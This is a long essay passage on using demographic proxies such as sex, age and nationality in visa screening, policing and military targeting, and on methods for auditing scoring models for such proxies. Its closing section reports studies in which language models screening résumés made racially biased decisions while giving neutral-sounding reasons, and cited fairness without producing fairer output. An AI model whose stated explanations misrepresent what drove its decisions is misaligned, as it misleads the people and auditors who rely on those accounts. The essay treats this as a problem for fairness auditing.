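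The government argued that it had chosen countries where al-Qaeda was active or had supporters, and that immigration law had long allowed distinctions by nationality. A federal appeals court upheld the programme in 2008. The rule would have covered the nationalities of all 19 hijackers, but it would have missed Richard Reid, the British citizen who tried to blow up an airliner with a shoe bomb in December 2001.

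The call-in programme used nationality, age and sex as proxies for terrorism, but it was an especially poor way to find terrorists because it relied on them to turn up. A man planning an attack had an obvious reason to stay away, while a student with an expired visa might come forward hoping to sort out his papers. The programme's main measurable result was immigration cases. The deportation figures show that many registrants had immigration problems, but not that these nationalities had more of them than others, because the government did not call in a comparable group of men from other countries.

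The Department of Homeland Security ended most re-registration in December 2003 and removed every country from the list in 2011. In December 2016 it repealed the regulations, calling the programme obsolete because newer systems collected much of the same information automatically.

### American vetting after NSEERS

The most important of those systems is the Automated Targeting System, run by Customs and Border Protection. It checks travellers against watchlists and against rules that analysts derive from past investigations and intelligence. According to the department's privacy assessments, it compares travellers with suspicious patterns but gives risk scores only to cargo. The rules are secret, partly to stop people from probing them, so outsiders cannot tell how much the rules depend on nationality, age or sex.

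In 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) sought software to predict whether visa applicants would commit crimes or terrorist acts, and whether they would contribute to society. Fifty-four computer scientists and other experts objected that no computational method could do this reliably. ICE dropped the machine-learning requirement in 2018.

US officials later took more interest in what travellers write online. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department was using AI to search foreign students' social media for apparent support for Hamas, with the aim of revoking their visas. In December 2025 Customs and Border Protection proposed requiring visa-free visitors to provide five years of social media information. Unlike a nationality, a post is something the traveller did, but it is still a proxy if officials are looking for membership of an armed group or violent intent.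 Software that cannot tell support for an armed group from opposition to a war would flag many protesters.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

SigmaRed argued that the Dutch system could not produce false positives, because it sorted applications and did not predict anything. This seems wrong, because the ministry treats some groups as risks, and a person on the intensive track who would have obeyed every rule is a false positive in the ordinary sense. It is difficult to measure how many such people there are.

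Suppose 10,000 people apply for visas. Officials refuse 1,000 and admit 9,000, of whom 90, or 1 per cent, overstay. Among those refused, the overstay rate could have been anything from zero to 100 per cent, because none of them had the chance to overstay. The rate for all applicants could therefore be anywhere between 0.9 and 10.9 per cent, and collecting more data on the people admitted would not narrow that range. This is the selective labels problem again, as with defendants whom a court keeps in jail.

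Comparing strict and lenient officials can help estimate how many refused visa applicants would have overstayed. Suppose an office assigns applications to officials at random. For every 1,000 applications, a strict official admits 850 people, of whom 9 overstay, and a lenient one admits 950, of whom 19 overstay. If the lenient official admits everyone the strict one would, the extra 100 people include 10 overstayers and 90 whom the strict official would have refused by mistake. The comparison doesn't cover the 50 applicants whom both officials would refuse. To learn about them, the government would have to admit some at random, which might be acceptable if they were suspected of planning to overstay, but not if they were suspected of planning a bombing.

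Even admitted travellers provide very little information about terrorism. If one visitor in a million plans an attack, then 10 million visitors include ten attackers. Any rule for dividing checks by risk, including Press's square-root rule, needs probabilities that nobody can estimate well from so few cases. A screen that flagged 1 per cent of the visitors and caught half the attackers would flag about 100,000 people to find five. Officials might refuse all five without finding out what they had planned. If no visitors carried out attacks, the agency could not tell from that whether it had turned away every attacker or had never had one among its applicants.

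## Whether group membership may count against a person

Suppose a border agency had perfect records showing that young men of one nationality were ten times as likely as other visitors to be planning an attack. Anyone who had opposed screening these men because the data were poor would have to drop that objection, but someone who thought it unfair to suspect a man because of what other men had done could still object.

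*SFFA and the Wrong of Race-Based Statistical Discrimination* (2026), a note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that generalising about college applicants by race is wrong even when the generalisation is accurate. It cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who defends many generalisations but calls a sound correlation "far from a sufficient condition" for using one.

Better data can fix an inaccurate proxy, but they cannot justify a proxy that would be wrong to use even if it were accurate. According to the officers, Lavender misidentified one in ten of the people in a sample it had marked. A critic who objected only to that error rate would have little reason to object if it fell to one in ten thousand.

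### The case for counting it

According to Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004), Schauer thinks society cannot do without generalisations. When he buys a sports car, his insurer charges him for the risks that most sports-car owners take, although he says he could prove that he does not take them. Risse and Zeckhauser, in *Racial Profiling*, defend some police use of race on similar grounds. Applied to any trait, including age or sex, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

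1. People with the trait are more likely to be a threat than people without it.
2. If officials ignore the trait, they will search the wrong people, and some threats they could have stopped will cost lives.
3. The extra burden on innocent people with the trait is small compared with these losses.
4. Officials may therefore count the trait against a person.

The correlation in the first premise comes from past cases, and it has to hold for the next one. *Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds* (2023) gives the example of copper, which has always expanded when heated, so the next piece probably will too. But if every man in a room so far has been a third son, that is no reason to expect the next man to be one. The paper argues that nobody should project a social group's crime rate into the future without being able to explain it, partly because people change their behaviour in response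 to how others classify them. The link between sex and violence is probably stable enough to pass this test in most places, but links between nationality and violence are much less reliable.

A correlation can even run in the opposite direction from the one people expect. Risse and Zeckhauser mention a 2003 newspaper report that Massachusetts police were far more likely to search the cars of black and Hispanic drivers they had stopped, although searches of white drivers more often led to drug charges. They point out that if white drivers really were more likely to carry drugs, efficient profiling would target white drivers.

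The second premise does not follow from the first, because other evidence may already capture whatever the trait would predict. Schauer said that flight attendants who feared young Middle Eastern men after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had more reason to fear a paroled explosives expert who belonged to a militia and had paid cash for a one-way ticket. He thinks people overuse race and ethnicity because these traits are so easy to see. The authorities searching for the Washington sniper in 2002 expected a white man working alone. The two black men responsible are believed to have driven through roadblocks with incriminating evidence in their car.

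Schauer also doubts that lives usually depend on the choice. Airport guards can ignore ethnicity and search more people instead, so fairness often requires passengers to arrive 30 minutes earlier for their flights. Risse and Zeckhauser mainly have hurried decisions in mind, such as those made by motorway police, who cannot search everyone. In most other settings, they expect a strong case for using much more information about the individual. Scoring someone from months of phone records is not a hurried decision. Car insurers used to rely on age and sex to estimate how well people drove, and some now use devices that record speed and braking. Such checks cost money, but the case for a crude proxy weakens as they get cheaper.

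On the third premise, Risse and Zeckhauser argue that resentment of profiling comes mostly from the racism around it. They conjecture that in a society like the United States but without racism, using race in police work would offend nobody. They also conjecture that banning profiling in the actual United States would leave black Americans only slightly better off. They note that police attention to men aged 15 to 40 offends hardly anyone.

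They admit that they cannot verify these conjectures. A harm that depends on an earlier injustice can still be large. Shoving someone with a broken rib causes a lot of extra pain, even if somebody else broke the rib. Their defence of unequal burdens explicitly assumes that no life-and-death cases arise, so it does not support the third premise when the burden is being hit by a missile.

### Evidence that would differ if the person were innocent

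One argument against counting a trait is about what kind of evidence can justify a verdict. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines that Tice fires 95 pellets at a man and Simonson, acting independently, fires 5. One pellet kills him, and nobody can tell who fired it. The probability that Tice did is 95 per cent, yet most people would hesitate to convict him of murder.

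Thomson's explanation is that the evidence lacks a causal connection to the fact in question. If a taxi was red, that would explain why a witness says it looked red. The count of pellets would be the same whoever had fired the fatal one, so a jury that convicted Tice on that basis would be right only by luck. Her point is not about accuracy, since she accepts that an eyewitness may be less reliable than a good statistic.

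Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, put a similar idea in terms of sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. They apply this to the gatecrasher case, a standard puzzle in the law of evidence. A thousand people attend a stadium event, but only ten bought tickets. John was there, so the probability that he got in without paying is 99 per cent. If a court convicted on that evidence, it would have to convict everybody, including the ten who paid.

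Suppose that at another event 500 of the 1,000 people paid. A camera picks out 495 of the 500 gatecrashers and 5 of the people who paid. Anyone it picks out is also 99 per cent likely to be guilty. But a person who paid has a 1 per cent chance of conviction here, compared with 100 per cent at the first event.

A demographic proxy resembles the ticket count. If a system marks a civilian man as a fighter because of his sex, he could clear himself only by changing his sex.

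The best reply comes from Enoch and colleagues themselves. They ask whether parents would choose for their children a legal system that convicts only on sensitive evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. Choosing the first, they say, would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge. They think courts should care about sensitivity for a practical reason. If John knows that the court will convict everyone at the stadium, whether or not they paid, he has no reason to buy a ticket.

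One argument against demographic targeting is that it weakens the incentive to stay out of armed groups. If an army treats every young man in a district as a fighter, staying out of the armed group does not protect any of them, and joining adds less risk. But this argument depends on people knowing or guessing the rule, so it would not rule out a secret rule that was accurate enough.

### Changing the penalty for John

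The table shows what happens if the authorities at the first event do the same thing to all 1,000 people.

| Action | Cost to each person who paid | Would having a ticket help John? |
|---|---|---|
| A fine equal to the ticket price | They pay twice, but could get a refund | No |
| A search for tickets | They lose a minute | Yes |
| A week's detention | They lose a week, which money only partly makes up for | No |
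| Killing | They lose their lives | No |

The answers in the last column have little to do with how severe the action is. The fine is mild, but John pays it whether or not he bought a ticket. The search, by contrast, produces the missing evidence. The objection about evidence therefore applies to small penalties as well as large ones, but it is much weaker against an inquiry that would quickly clear an innocent person. A week's detention could become such an inquiry if an officer checked everyone's ticket on the first morning.

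How sure the authorities need to be depends on the penalty. Thomson gives the example of a person who says there is cold chicken in the icebox. Remembering putting it there is enough if a mistake would only send someone to the kitchen for nothing, but the speaker should get up and look if a mistake would be terrible.

Let M be the harm of acting against an innocent person, and O the harm of leaving a guilty one alone. If nothing else mattered, the authorities should act when the probability of guilt, p, satisfies

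p × O > (1 − p) × M

For John, p is 0.99, so the authorities should act if M is less than 99 times O. Fining an innocent person the price of a ticket is about as bad as letting someone in free, so the formula justifies a fine. It doesn't justify killing, which is more than 99 times as bad as letting someone in free. But suppose the 990 are fighters, each of whom would otherwise kill one person. O and M are then both one life, and the formula justifies killing all 1,000 people, including ten civilians. Someone who rejects that conclusion needs a reason that the formula leaves out, such as the difference between killing a person and failing to save one.

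### The same innocent people

Another objection is that errors based on a fixed trait keep falling on the same people. Risse and Zeckhauser describe Elmo Randolph, a black dentist in New Jersey whom state troopers stopped more than fifty times between 1991 and 2000. By his account, he did not speed and never received a ticket.

Suppose guards at a checkpoint search 10 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women, and a man and a woman each pass through 500 times a year on the way to and from work. The guards will search him about 50 times and her about 5 times. If half the people passing through are men, searching 5.5 per cent of both sexes would take the same number of searches, and the man and the woman would each be searched about 27 times. Fifty searches a year are not trivial, even if one may be, and other agencies may also be selecting people by sex.

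This objection depends on the stakes, since even a thousand unnoticed database checks might do an innocent person little harm. When the rule is used to decide whom to kill, the repeated harm falls on the community rather than on one person, because a village can lose one innocent man after another to the same rule.

Risse and Zeckhauser answer that public goods often burden people unequally. People who live beside a new runway put up with the noise, and many countries conscript only young men. They think such a burden can be fair if the people who bear it benefit overall, or if the state compensates them, for example by paying everyone police search but do not arrest.

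The answer works best for age, because a young man who puts up with extra searches may later be an old man whom the same policy protects. Risse and Zeckhauser compare this arrangement to a contract between generations. Men do not normally become women, so the same reasoning does not justify burdens based on sex. The answer works worst for foreigners. A villager in Pakistan has no vote in the country that sends the drones, may gain nothing from its security, and cannot be compensated for his own death.

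### Whether the suspicion demeans

Hellman also argues that treating groups differently is wrong when it demeans people by marking them, in its social context, as having lower moral worth. Whether it demeans them does not depend on how accurate the classification is, and depends only partly on material harm. Separate drinking fountains for black and white Americans would have been demeaning even if the water had been identical. *On Racial Profiling*, a law review comment, compares the stigma of profiling with the stigma that the US Supreme Court found in laws excluding same-sex couples from marriage.

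One could reply that suspicion of young men does not usually express contempt for them. Hosein (2018) argues that history and social conditions determine which groups a state may profile. On his view, profiling African Americans or Muslims is impermissible, while profiling white men may be permissible.

American forces applied the label "military-age male" to men in Afghanistan, Iraq and Vietnam, not to men in general, so in practice it combined sex and age with nationality. Risse and Zeckhauser say that police must profile even-handedly, including when the likely offenders are white. By the same standard, a government could ask whether it would accept the same rule for its own citizens in a district where gunmen were hiding. If it would not, some trait besides sex and age is counting against the people it targets. A defender could answer that the war explains the difference. This may be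 true of a rule for surveillance, but it is harder to believe of a rule for killing people.

### Whether choosing one's conduct makes a difference

Behavioural proxies seem fairer because people can choose what they do. That is a good reason to prefer them if a person could reasonably have acted otherwise and knew that the conduct would count against him. Many of the patterns armies look for do not meet these conditions.

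A man can stay away from the funeral of a cousin who was a fighter, but he may lose his standing in the family if he does. Going does not mean he has accepted the risk of an attack. His presence is also weak evidence that he is a threat, since a cousin would have gone either way. If attendance counts against people, the burden in a long war will fall repeatedly on the same families, because they have the most funerals to attend.

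Changing phones is easier to avoid, at least for people who can afford to keep one. An army could announce that it treats frequent changes as suspicious, but this would warn fighters as well as civilians. If it keeps the rule secret, civilians cannot choose to comply. Even a public rule would discourage changing phones rather than fighting, since a fighter could lower his score just by keeping his phone.

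People have little choice about living with relatives. They do not choose who their relatives are, and a family that has lost its home may have only one house to go to. Using this to raise a man's risk score is much like using his ethnicity.

Whether the conduct is itself part of the threat seems to matter more than choice. Carrying ammunition to a unit under fire is part of the threat, while going to a funeral is not.

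### How sure a soldier must be

A police officer may normally shoot someone only in response to an immediate threat. In war, an army may attack a member of an enemy force who is asleep, so a person mistaken for a member can be killed while doing nothing dangerous. The legal presumption of civilian status does not specify how much doubt should prevent an attack. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that abstract discussions tend to treat the required certainty as a single threshold.

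Soldiers and police officers sometimes face a risk if they wait. Suppose a man keeps walking towards a checkpoint after soldiers shout at him to stop. They think there is a 10 per cent chance that he has a bomb that would kill 20 of them. On average, 2 soldiers would die if they waited, and 0.9 civilians would die if they shot. If soldiers' and civilians' lives count equally, the soldiers should shoot him, although he is nine times as likely to be a civilian as a bomber.

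Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, rejects that kind of balancing. He argues that soldiers may not intentionally kill anyone unless they reasonably believe the person is a combatant. Above that minimum, the certainty they need depends on how much harm a mistake would do, but killing counts as worse than letting someone die. Danger to the soldiers can therefore lower the required certainty, but not below reasonable belief. They must either accept whatever risk it takes to reach the required certainty or hold their fire. At this checkpoint they would have to wait, take cover or try another warning.

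*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replies that the minimum should be a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the person is more likely than not to be a combatant. It also gives less weight to the difference between killing and letting die, because soldiers owe special duties to their comrades. This position would make it easier to justify shooting a man who was 60 per cent likely to be a bomber, but would still protect the man at the checkpoint.

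Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, argues that a fixed threshold like "beyond a reasonable doubt" faces insurmountable obstacles, and prefers to build moral rules into decision theory. Such a theory need not treat all lives alike. Frowe (2018) notes in *Symposium on Seth Lazar's Sparing Civilians* that Lazar's book opens with the claim that "killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers". Suppose the theory counts killing an innocent person as five times as bad as failing to save someone. Shooting the man then has an expected badness of 4.5, against 2 for waiting, so the soldiers must wait. If the bomb would kill 100 people, the figure for waiting rises to 10, and they may shoot.

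Haque's minimum would still forbid it. The disagreement is about whether enough lives at risk can ever justify intentionally killing someone who is probably a civilian. Haque's view gives civilians firmer protection, but it can require soldiers to accept a disaster. The decision-theoretic view avoids that, but someone has to choose the weights, and an army under pressure might choose weights that suit it.

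The two approaches differ less when the soldier is in no danger. Haque holds that, with rare exceptions, an army needs conclusive reason to believe that someone is a combatant before a targeted killing of a person who poses no immediate threat. Decision theory also favours waiting if analysts can watch a man for another week without losing much. A commander may fear that the man will kill someone during that week, but he needs evidence about the man to support that fear, and a drone operator cannot cite danger to himself as a reason to strike.

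On either view, being an adult man is far from enough by itself, since in the invented territory an adult man had only a 12 per cent probability of being a fighter. But it could still decide a close case. If other evidence, independent of age and sex, made someone 85 per cent likely to be a fighter, learning that he was an adult man would raise that to 96 per cent. A decision theorist could count the whole increase. For Thomson, the added 11 points would not provide the missing connection between the evidence and what this man had done.

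## Finding demographic proxies in scoring models

Anyone deciding whether a score should be allowed to count a man's age or sex against him first has to find out whether it does. How much they can learn depends on what the software's owner lets them see.

| What the tester has | What the tester can do | What the tester still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| The scores alone | Count how many people are above the threshold | Whether age or sex makes any difference |
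| The scores and each person's age, sex and evidence | Compare men and women with the same evidence against them | Which part of the model causes a gap |
| The model and its training data | Change one input and rerun the model, examine each step of the calculation, and study how people assigned the labels | Whether the labels are true |

Outsiders can rarely examine more than a model's scores and the demographic data of the people scored. Chicago published its Strategic Subject List scores with each person's race and sex, but researchers had to guess at the formula. Armies normally release none of this information, so only their own staff or an official inspector could test their software.

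### Why deleting age or sex is not enough

A developer who wants a score to ignore sex usually starts by deleting the column that records it, but the other features may still reveal it, as night driving and football chat groups did in the invented army data.

To measure how much the other features reveal about a deleted trait, a tester can train a second model to predict the trait from them. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) did this for several well-known datasets and scored the predictions by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.93 for sex in American census data on income, 0.79 for being 25 or younger in German credit data, and 0.69 for race in the COMPAS data.

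A single feature can be a near-perfect proxy for some people and still look weak on average. The census data include each person's relationship to the head of the household, and nearly everyone listed as "husband" is male. Yet *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* calculates that the overall association between this feature and sex is only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the feature also includes values that apply to both sexes.

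*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* distinguishes proxy capacity, which is the ability of data to reveal a trait, from proxy use, which is a program's use of that information. A photograph of a face usually reveals skin colour, but a program that processes the photograph may not use that information.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a draft Colorado rule under which an insurer fits its model twice, with and without the protected trait. If a variable's weight shifts, that variable may have been acting as a proxy for the trait. The alternative is to predict the trait from the other variables, as Ceccon and colleagues did. This test depends less on the form of the pricing model, but it shows only that the variables could act as a proxy, not how far the insurer's model uses them as one.

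### Looking inside a decision tree

Datta and colleagues break a model into components, the intermediate steps of its calculation, and call a component a proxy if it is strongly associated with a protected trait and influences the output.

Let C be the component's result and Z the trait. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and H(C | Z) is the uncertainty that remains about C once Z is known. Then

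association = 1 − [H(C | Z) + H(Z | C)] / H(C, Z)

The measure is 0 if the two variables are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Because it depends on how well each variable predicts the other, it does not flag the bank whose choice of postcodes is unrelated to race, even though a full postcode would predict race well.

To measure a component's influence, the tester picks a random person, replaces the component's result for that person with its result for another random person, and leaves everything else unchanged. The influence is the probability that the model's output changes.

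Suppose software flags people for questioning in a population of 500 men and 500 women. It first checks whether someone belongs to a football chat group, which includes 450 of the men and 50 of the women. It flags members of the group if they recently changed phones, and everyone else if they recently changed address. A fifth of people recently changed phones, and a fifth recently changed address. The two changes are independent of each other, of sex and of the chat group.

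| | Flagged in the chat group | Flagged outside it | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 90 of 450 | 10 of 50 | 100 of 500 |
| Women | 10 of 50 | 90 of 450 | 100 of 500 |

Anyone who compared only the totals would find that the software treats the sexes equally. But the chat group gives a different answer. Knowing someone's sex leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about membership, knowing membership leaves 0.47 bits about sex, and the joint entropy is 1.47 bits. The association is therefore 1 − 0.94/1.47, or 0.36. (This scale is severe, since membership matches sex in 90 per cent of cases.)

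Two randomly chosen people differ in chat group membership half the time. When they differ, swapping the result changes the software's decision only if the first person changed a phone or an address but not both, which has a probability of 32 per cent. The influence is half of that, or 0.16. If the tester had set a minimum of, say, 0.1 for both measures, the chat group would count as a proxy for sex. Among people who changed phones but not address, the software flags 90 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women.

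The method also works on real data. Datta and colleagues deleted sex from the census data and trained a tree to predict income, as a bank might when deciding on loans. The tree's first split was on relationship status.

Datta and colleagues also proved that no definition based purely on what a model computes can satisfy four plausible requirements for proxy use, so they examine how the program is written. A dishonest developer could therefore rewrite the program to hide the proxy. The method can also miss a large number of weak proxies that matter only in combination, and it needs the protected trait for everyone in the test data. They leave deep learning to future work.

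### Linear scores in two law-enforcement datasets

Many risk scores simply add up weighted features, and such a sum has no natural steps to examine. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, therefore let a component include any fraction of each term. If the score is β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ, a component is

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1

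The association between a component P and the trait is their squared correlation, and the influence of P is its variance divided by the variance of the score. An optimisation program looks for the most influential component whose association is above a chosen minimum. This took less than a second in the reported experiments.

The researchers applied their proxy-detection method to 290,085 people on Chicago's Strategic Subject List. Since they did not have the list's scoring formula, they fitted a linear model that reproduced about 80 per cent of the variation in the scores. The model contained only weak proxies for race. Among components whose association with race was at least 0.03, the most influential accounted for 11 per cent of the variance in the model's scores. When the minimum association was raised to 0.04, this fell to 4 per cent. Proxies for sex were weaker still. Much of the link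 with race came from gang membership, and when the researchers exempted that feature as a plausible cause of violence, no remaining proxy had an association with race above 0.033.

This is fairly good evidence that the formula did not use proxies for race or sex, although a proxy could account for some of the fifth of the variation that the substitute model missed. It is weaker evidence about the list as a whole, because the police decided whom to record as a gang member, and exempting that feature assumes they did so fairly. The analysis also did not test for age, which the formula used directly, without needing a proxy.

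The other dataset describes 1,994 American communities. Yeom and colleagues removed the variables that directly measure race and trained a model on the remaining 90 to predict violent crime. They represented race by the difference between the black and white shares of each community's population. This difference had an association of 0.48 with recorded violent crime but 0.65 with the model's predictions, so the model exaggerated the link. The strongest association between race and any single variable was 0.73, while a component combining 58 variables reached 0.85, so deleting any one variable would hardly have helped.

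### A threshold for one feature

Sharma proposes a simpler test of proxy capacity. The tester divides a feature's values into regions, such as ten equal slices of the population, and finds the share of people in each region who belong to a given demographic group. The feature counts as a proxy if the highest share reaches a threshold T.

A fixed threshold would treat rare and common groups differently. In a region that is 95 per cent male, men are 19 times as common relative to women as they are in a population that is half male. For a group that makes up 3 per cent of the population, reaching 95 per cent would take a factor of about 614. Sharma instead fixes the factor, B, and calculates the threshold from the group's share of the population, π:

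T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

B, called a Bayes factor, is the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule, applied here to membership of a demographic group instead of threat status. With B = 19 and π = 0.5, T is 9.5/10, or 95 per cent. With the same B and π = 0.03, T is 0.57/1.54, or about 37 per cent.

Looking for the range of a feature's values with the highest share of group members catches proxies that averages miss. In one of Sharma's simulations, group members made up 20 per cent of the population but 91 per cent of those within a narrow band of a feature's values, even though the feature's overall correlation with membership was only 0.02.

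Very small regions can have high shares by chance, and a region with one person always has a share of 0 or 100 per cent. All 23 people from Laos in the census data have the same recorded race, but that is still consistent with a true rate of about 88 per cent. Sharma recommends comparing the threshold with the lower end of a confidence interval. If testers have to guess people's groups, as lenders often guess race from surnames and addresses, the guesses will lower high shares, so testers have to lower the threshold too.

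Sharma built the test for lending. His employer, the lender Upstart, funded the work and has applied for patents on the methods. Lenders choose B themselves, and they have a commercial interest in a test that lets them keep useful features. Sharma suggests using features that people already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points, but there is no comparable agreement about which features may count towards a decision to attack.

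Threat scores also raise a problem that lending does not. If an armed group recruits only men, everyone carrying its written orders may be male, so the test would flag some of the best evidence of membership as a proxy for sex. Someone has to separate evidence from proxies before running the test. The test can also miss important proxies. The chat group in the decision tree is 90 per cent male, a factor of only 9, so it would pass at B = 19.

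Testing features one at a time can miss proxies formed by combining features. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* cites a British case about a swimming pool that let people in free once they reached state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Being below pension age was only weakly related to sex in the whole population, but among people aged 60 to 64, all the men and none of the women were below it.

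### Testing for substitution directly

None of these methods can fully show whether sex has replaced evidence of threat status. To test for this substitution directly, an auditor can check whether scores still differ by sex or age among people with the same individual evidence against them. An auditor who can run the model can also do a minimal-pair test, which means changing only a person's recorded age to see whether the score changes.

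Rudin and colleagues came close to the first approach when they found that COMPAS scores fell with age among defendants with no known criminal history, though they drew the curve for violence from only 92 people. Their work also shows how a poor comparison can lead researchers to attribute an effect to the wrong trait. ProPublica had reported that black defendants got higher scores after accounting for age, sex and criminal history, but it assumed that scores fell with age in a straight line. If the relationship is curved, part of the effect of youth can look like an effect of race. Comparing people of the same age avoids that assumption.

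The auditor should then measure accuracy among adult men alone, since the AUC for a whole population can hide failure among them. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, give the general formula:

AUC overall = Σ P(a | threat) × P(b | no threat) × AUC(a, b)

The sum covers every pair of groups a and b. AUC(a, b) is the chance that a random threat from group a scores above a random harmless person from group b, so AUC(men, men) is the accuracy among men.

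However, accuracy within each group can hide errors in how a model ranks people from different groups. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on the COMPAS data that was slightly more accurate among black defendants (AUC of 0.74) than among white ones (0.70). But it rated a black defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a white defendant who committed a violent crime only 60 per cent of the time. With the races reversed, the figure was 81 per cent. An auditor of a threat score should likewise check how often harmless men score higher than dangerous women.

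A model can be less accurate within a group than overall without being faulty. *Age, Sex, and Waist-to-Height Ratio Approach the Discrimination of Fifty-Four Model Inputs*, a study of high blood pressure in Chile, reports an AUC of 0.89 overall but about 0.75 within each of three age bands. This drop is expected, according to the study, because age is a strong predictor and barely varies within a band. For a threat score, accuracy among men matters because men are the people the army has to tell apart. Deleting age from the Chilean model lowered its overall AUC only to 0.86, so a small loss of accuracy after deleting a trait does not prove that the trait was unimportant.

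### How a biased score can pass

Counting a proxy as evidence hides its effect, as with the prepaid phone. The decision tree always gives the same result to a man and a woman with the same chat-group membership, phone history and address history, so the software passes if the auditor counts the chat group as individual evidence. An auditor who leaves it out finds the gap of 90 to 10 per cent among people who changed only their phones.

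Controlling for a variable that isn't a real reason for a decision can make a biased decision look fair. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) call this included-variable bias in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*. Leaving out a real reason is the opposite error, and it can make a fair decision look biased. Jung and colleagues propose estimating each person's risk from all the available data, including race, and then comparing how officials treat people with equal risk. In 2.2 million New York police stops, officers were more likely to search black and Hispanic people than white people with the same estimated risk of carrying a weapon. The gap was much larger than in a standard analysis that controlled for every recorded variable.

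That method is suited to testing whether police search one group more than its risk justifies. It would not detect substitution in a threat score, because it allows the score to weight sex by how well it predicts threat, so even a score based on sex alone would pass if it were accurate.

A score can also pass an audit easily when a group is small. Suppose it flags half the men with a certain set of evidence, and 3 of the 12 women with the same evidence. The true rate for women could be anywhere from about 5 to 57 per cent, so an auditor who finds "no significant difference" has too few women to tell whether there is one. A better rule would pass the score only if the data rule out a large gap.

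Testing a score only on men can still give a misleading result if the labels were based on a proxy such as age. Suppose half of 1,000 men are under 30, and fighters are equally common in both halves. Analysts who are suspicious of youth list 20 per cent of the younger men as fighters and 5 per cent of the older ones. A score that used only youth would have an AUC of 0.67 against those labels, but 0.5 against the men's actual status. If the army recorded every man it killed as a combatant, the test would be impossible on those records because they would contain no men labelled as civilians.

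The problem is worse when the trait can be inferred from the other features. Ceccon and colleagues relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women in the census data as "low income", then trained a model without the sex column. The gap between the shares of high-earning men and women that the model correctly identified rose from 8 to 21 percentage points. In the COMPAS data, where race is harder to infer from the features, the same change had no clear effect. The researchers could measure this because they had not changed the test labels. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) examines a similar bias in medicine, where doctors test some groups less than others. An army that tests its software on its own files has no untouched labels, so it would need to investigate a sample of people independently.

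### Removing, adjusting or restricting

Removing a strong proxy sometimes helps. When Ceccon and colleagues deleted, one by one, the features most closely tied to sex, biased labels did progressively less damage. But if the proxy is spread over 58 variables, removing them all may leave little of the model.

Datta and colleagues' program makes a smaller change, replacing part of the calculation with a constant. It chooses the replacement that reduces accuracy least while bringing the proxy below the chosen limits. In the census tree, the program kept the question about relationship status but made that question much less influential by changing a later one about education.

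Sharma instead adjusts the feature, using a second model that calculates a correction from each person's other features and adds it to the original value. This model is trained to lower the highest group share while changing the feature as little as possible. In Californian income data, little schooling revealed membership of one racial category with a factor of 3.2. One version of the adjustment reduced this factor to about 1.4 and kept roughly three-quarters of the accuracy that deleting the feature would have lost. Random noise strong enough to have a similar effect made the feature useless.

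That may be a good trade-off for a lender. For a threat score, it could make matters worse, because the adjusted feature would pass the test while the other features together still revealed who was a man. The army would then have a certificate that its software does not use sex, even though the software might still work mainly by picking out men.

Removing demographic proxies from a model, even perfectly, adds no information about anyone. In the invented territory, where 12 per cent of adult men are fighters, a score based only on sex and age would become 3 per cent for everyone, the population average, once the army removed those two inputs. The army would no longer treat men as suspects for being men, but it would be no better at telling fighters from civilians. That would require other evidence, such as a captured document or a witness.

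Restricting what a score may trigger deals with that gap more directly. The earlier score gave 30 points to any man aged 16 to 45 and up to 70 for individual evidence. An army could rule that nobody becomes a target without 50 points of individual evidence, whatever the total. Lowering the cutoff on a busy day then could not make a target of a man with no evidence against him. If the cutoff were above 50, age and sex could still decide the outcome for a man who met that minimum. A stricter rule would therefore ignore those 30 points in any decision to attack and use the total only to choose whose file an analyst reads first.

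A restriction of this kind is the most dependable remedy for scores with severe consequences because it does not require anyone to find every proxy. Someone still has to check that the 50 points come from individual evidence, since owning a prepaid phone or attending a funeral could easily be counted as such. The restriction also depends on what analysts do with the file. If the army does not record which evidence they opened before approving a target, nobody can tell whether they used the score only to order their work or relied on it to make the decision.

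## Finding demographic proxies in language and vision models

The tests for scoring models start with a list of features that an auditor can delete, swap or compare with a trait. Language and vision models have no such list because they take in a whole document or picture. An intelligence report that never states someone's sex may still give their name, job and clothing, and a photograph usually shows their sex and rough age.

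A very small cue can act as a demographic proxy. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen job applicants using anonymous résumés. They added one line saying that the applicant belonged to a university's alumni network, and varied the university between historically black institutions (Howard and Morehouse) and mostly white ones (Georgetown and Emory). The models' decisions became biased although no résumé mentioned race, and the reasons they gave before deciding sounded neutral. A university also indicates prestige and region, as the researchers acknowledge, but the bias shrank when they suppressed the models' internal representation of race.

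A model can also mention fairness in its explanations without producing fairer output. In *Analysing LLM Persona Generation and Fairness Interpretation in Polarised Geopolitical Contexts*, Aizaz and Nguyen (2026) had five models invent Palestinian and Israeli people, told them to avoid harmful assumptions, and asked them to explain their choices. The explanations consistently mentioned fairness, but the invented people changed in different ways from model to model, and the Palestinians often remained poorer.

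An auditor needs minimal-pair tests, in which two inputs differ only in the demographic cue. If the answers differ consistently, the cue affected them, regardless of any explanation the model generates.

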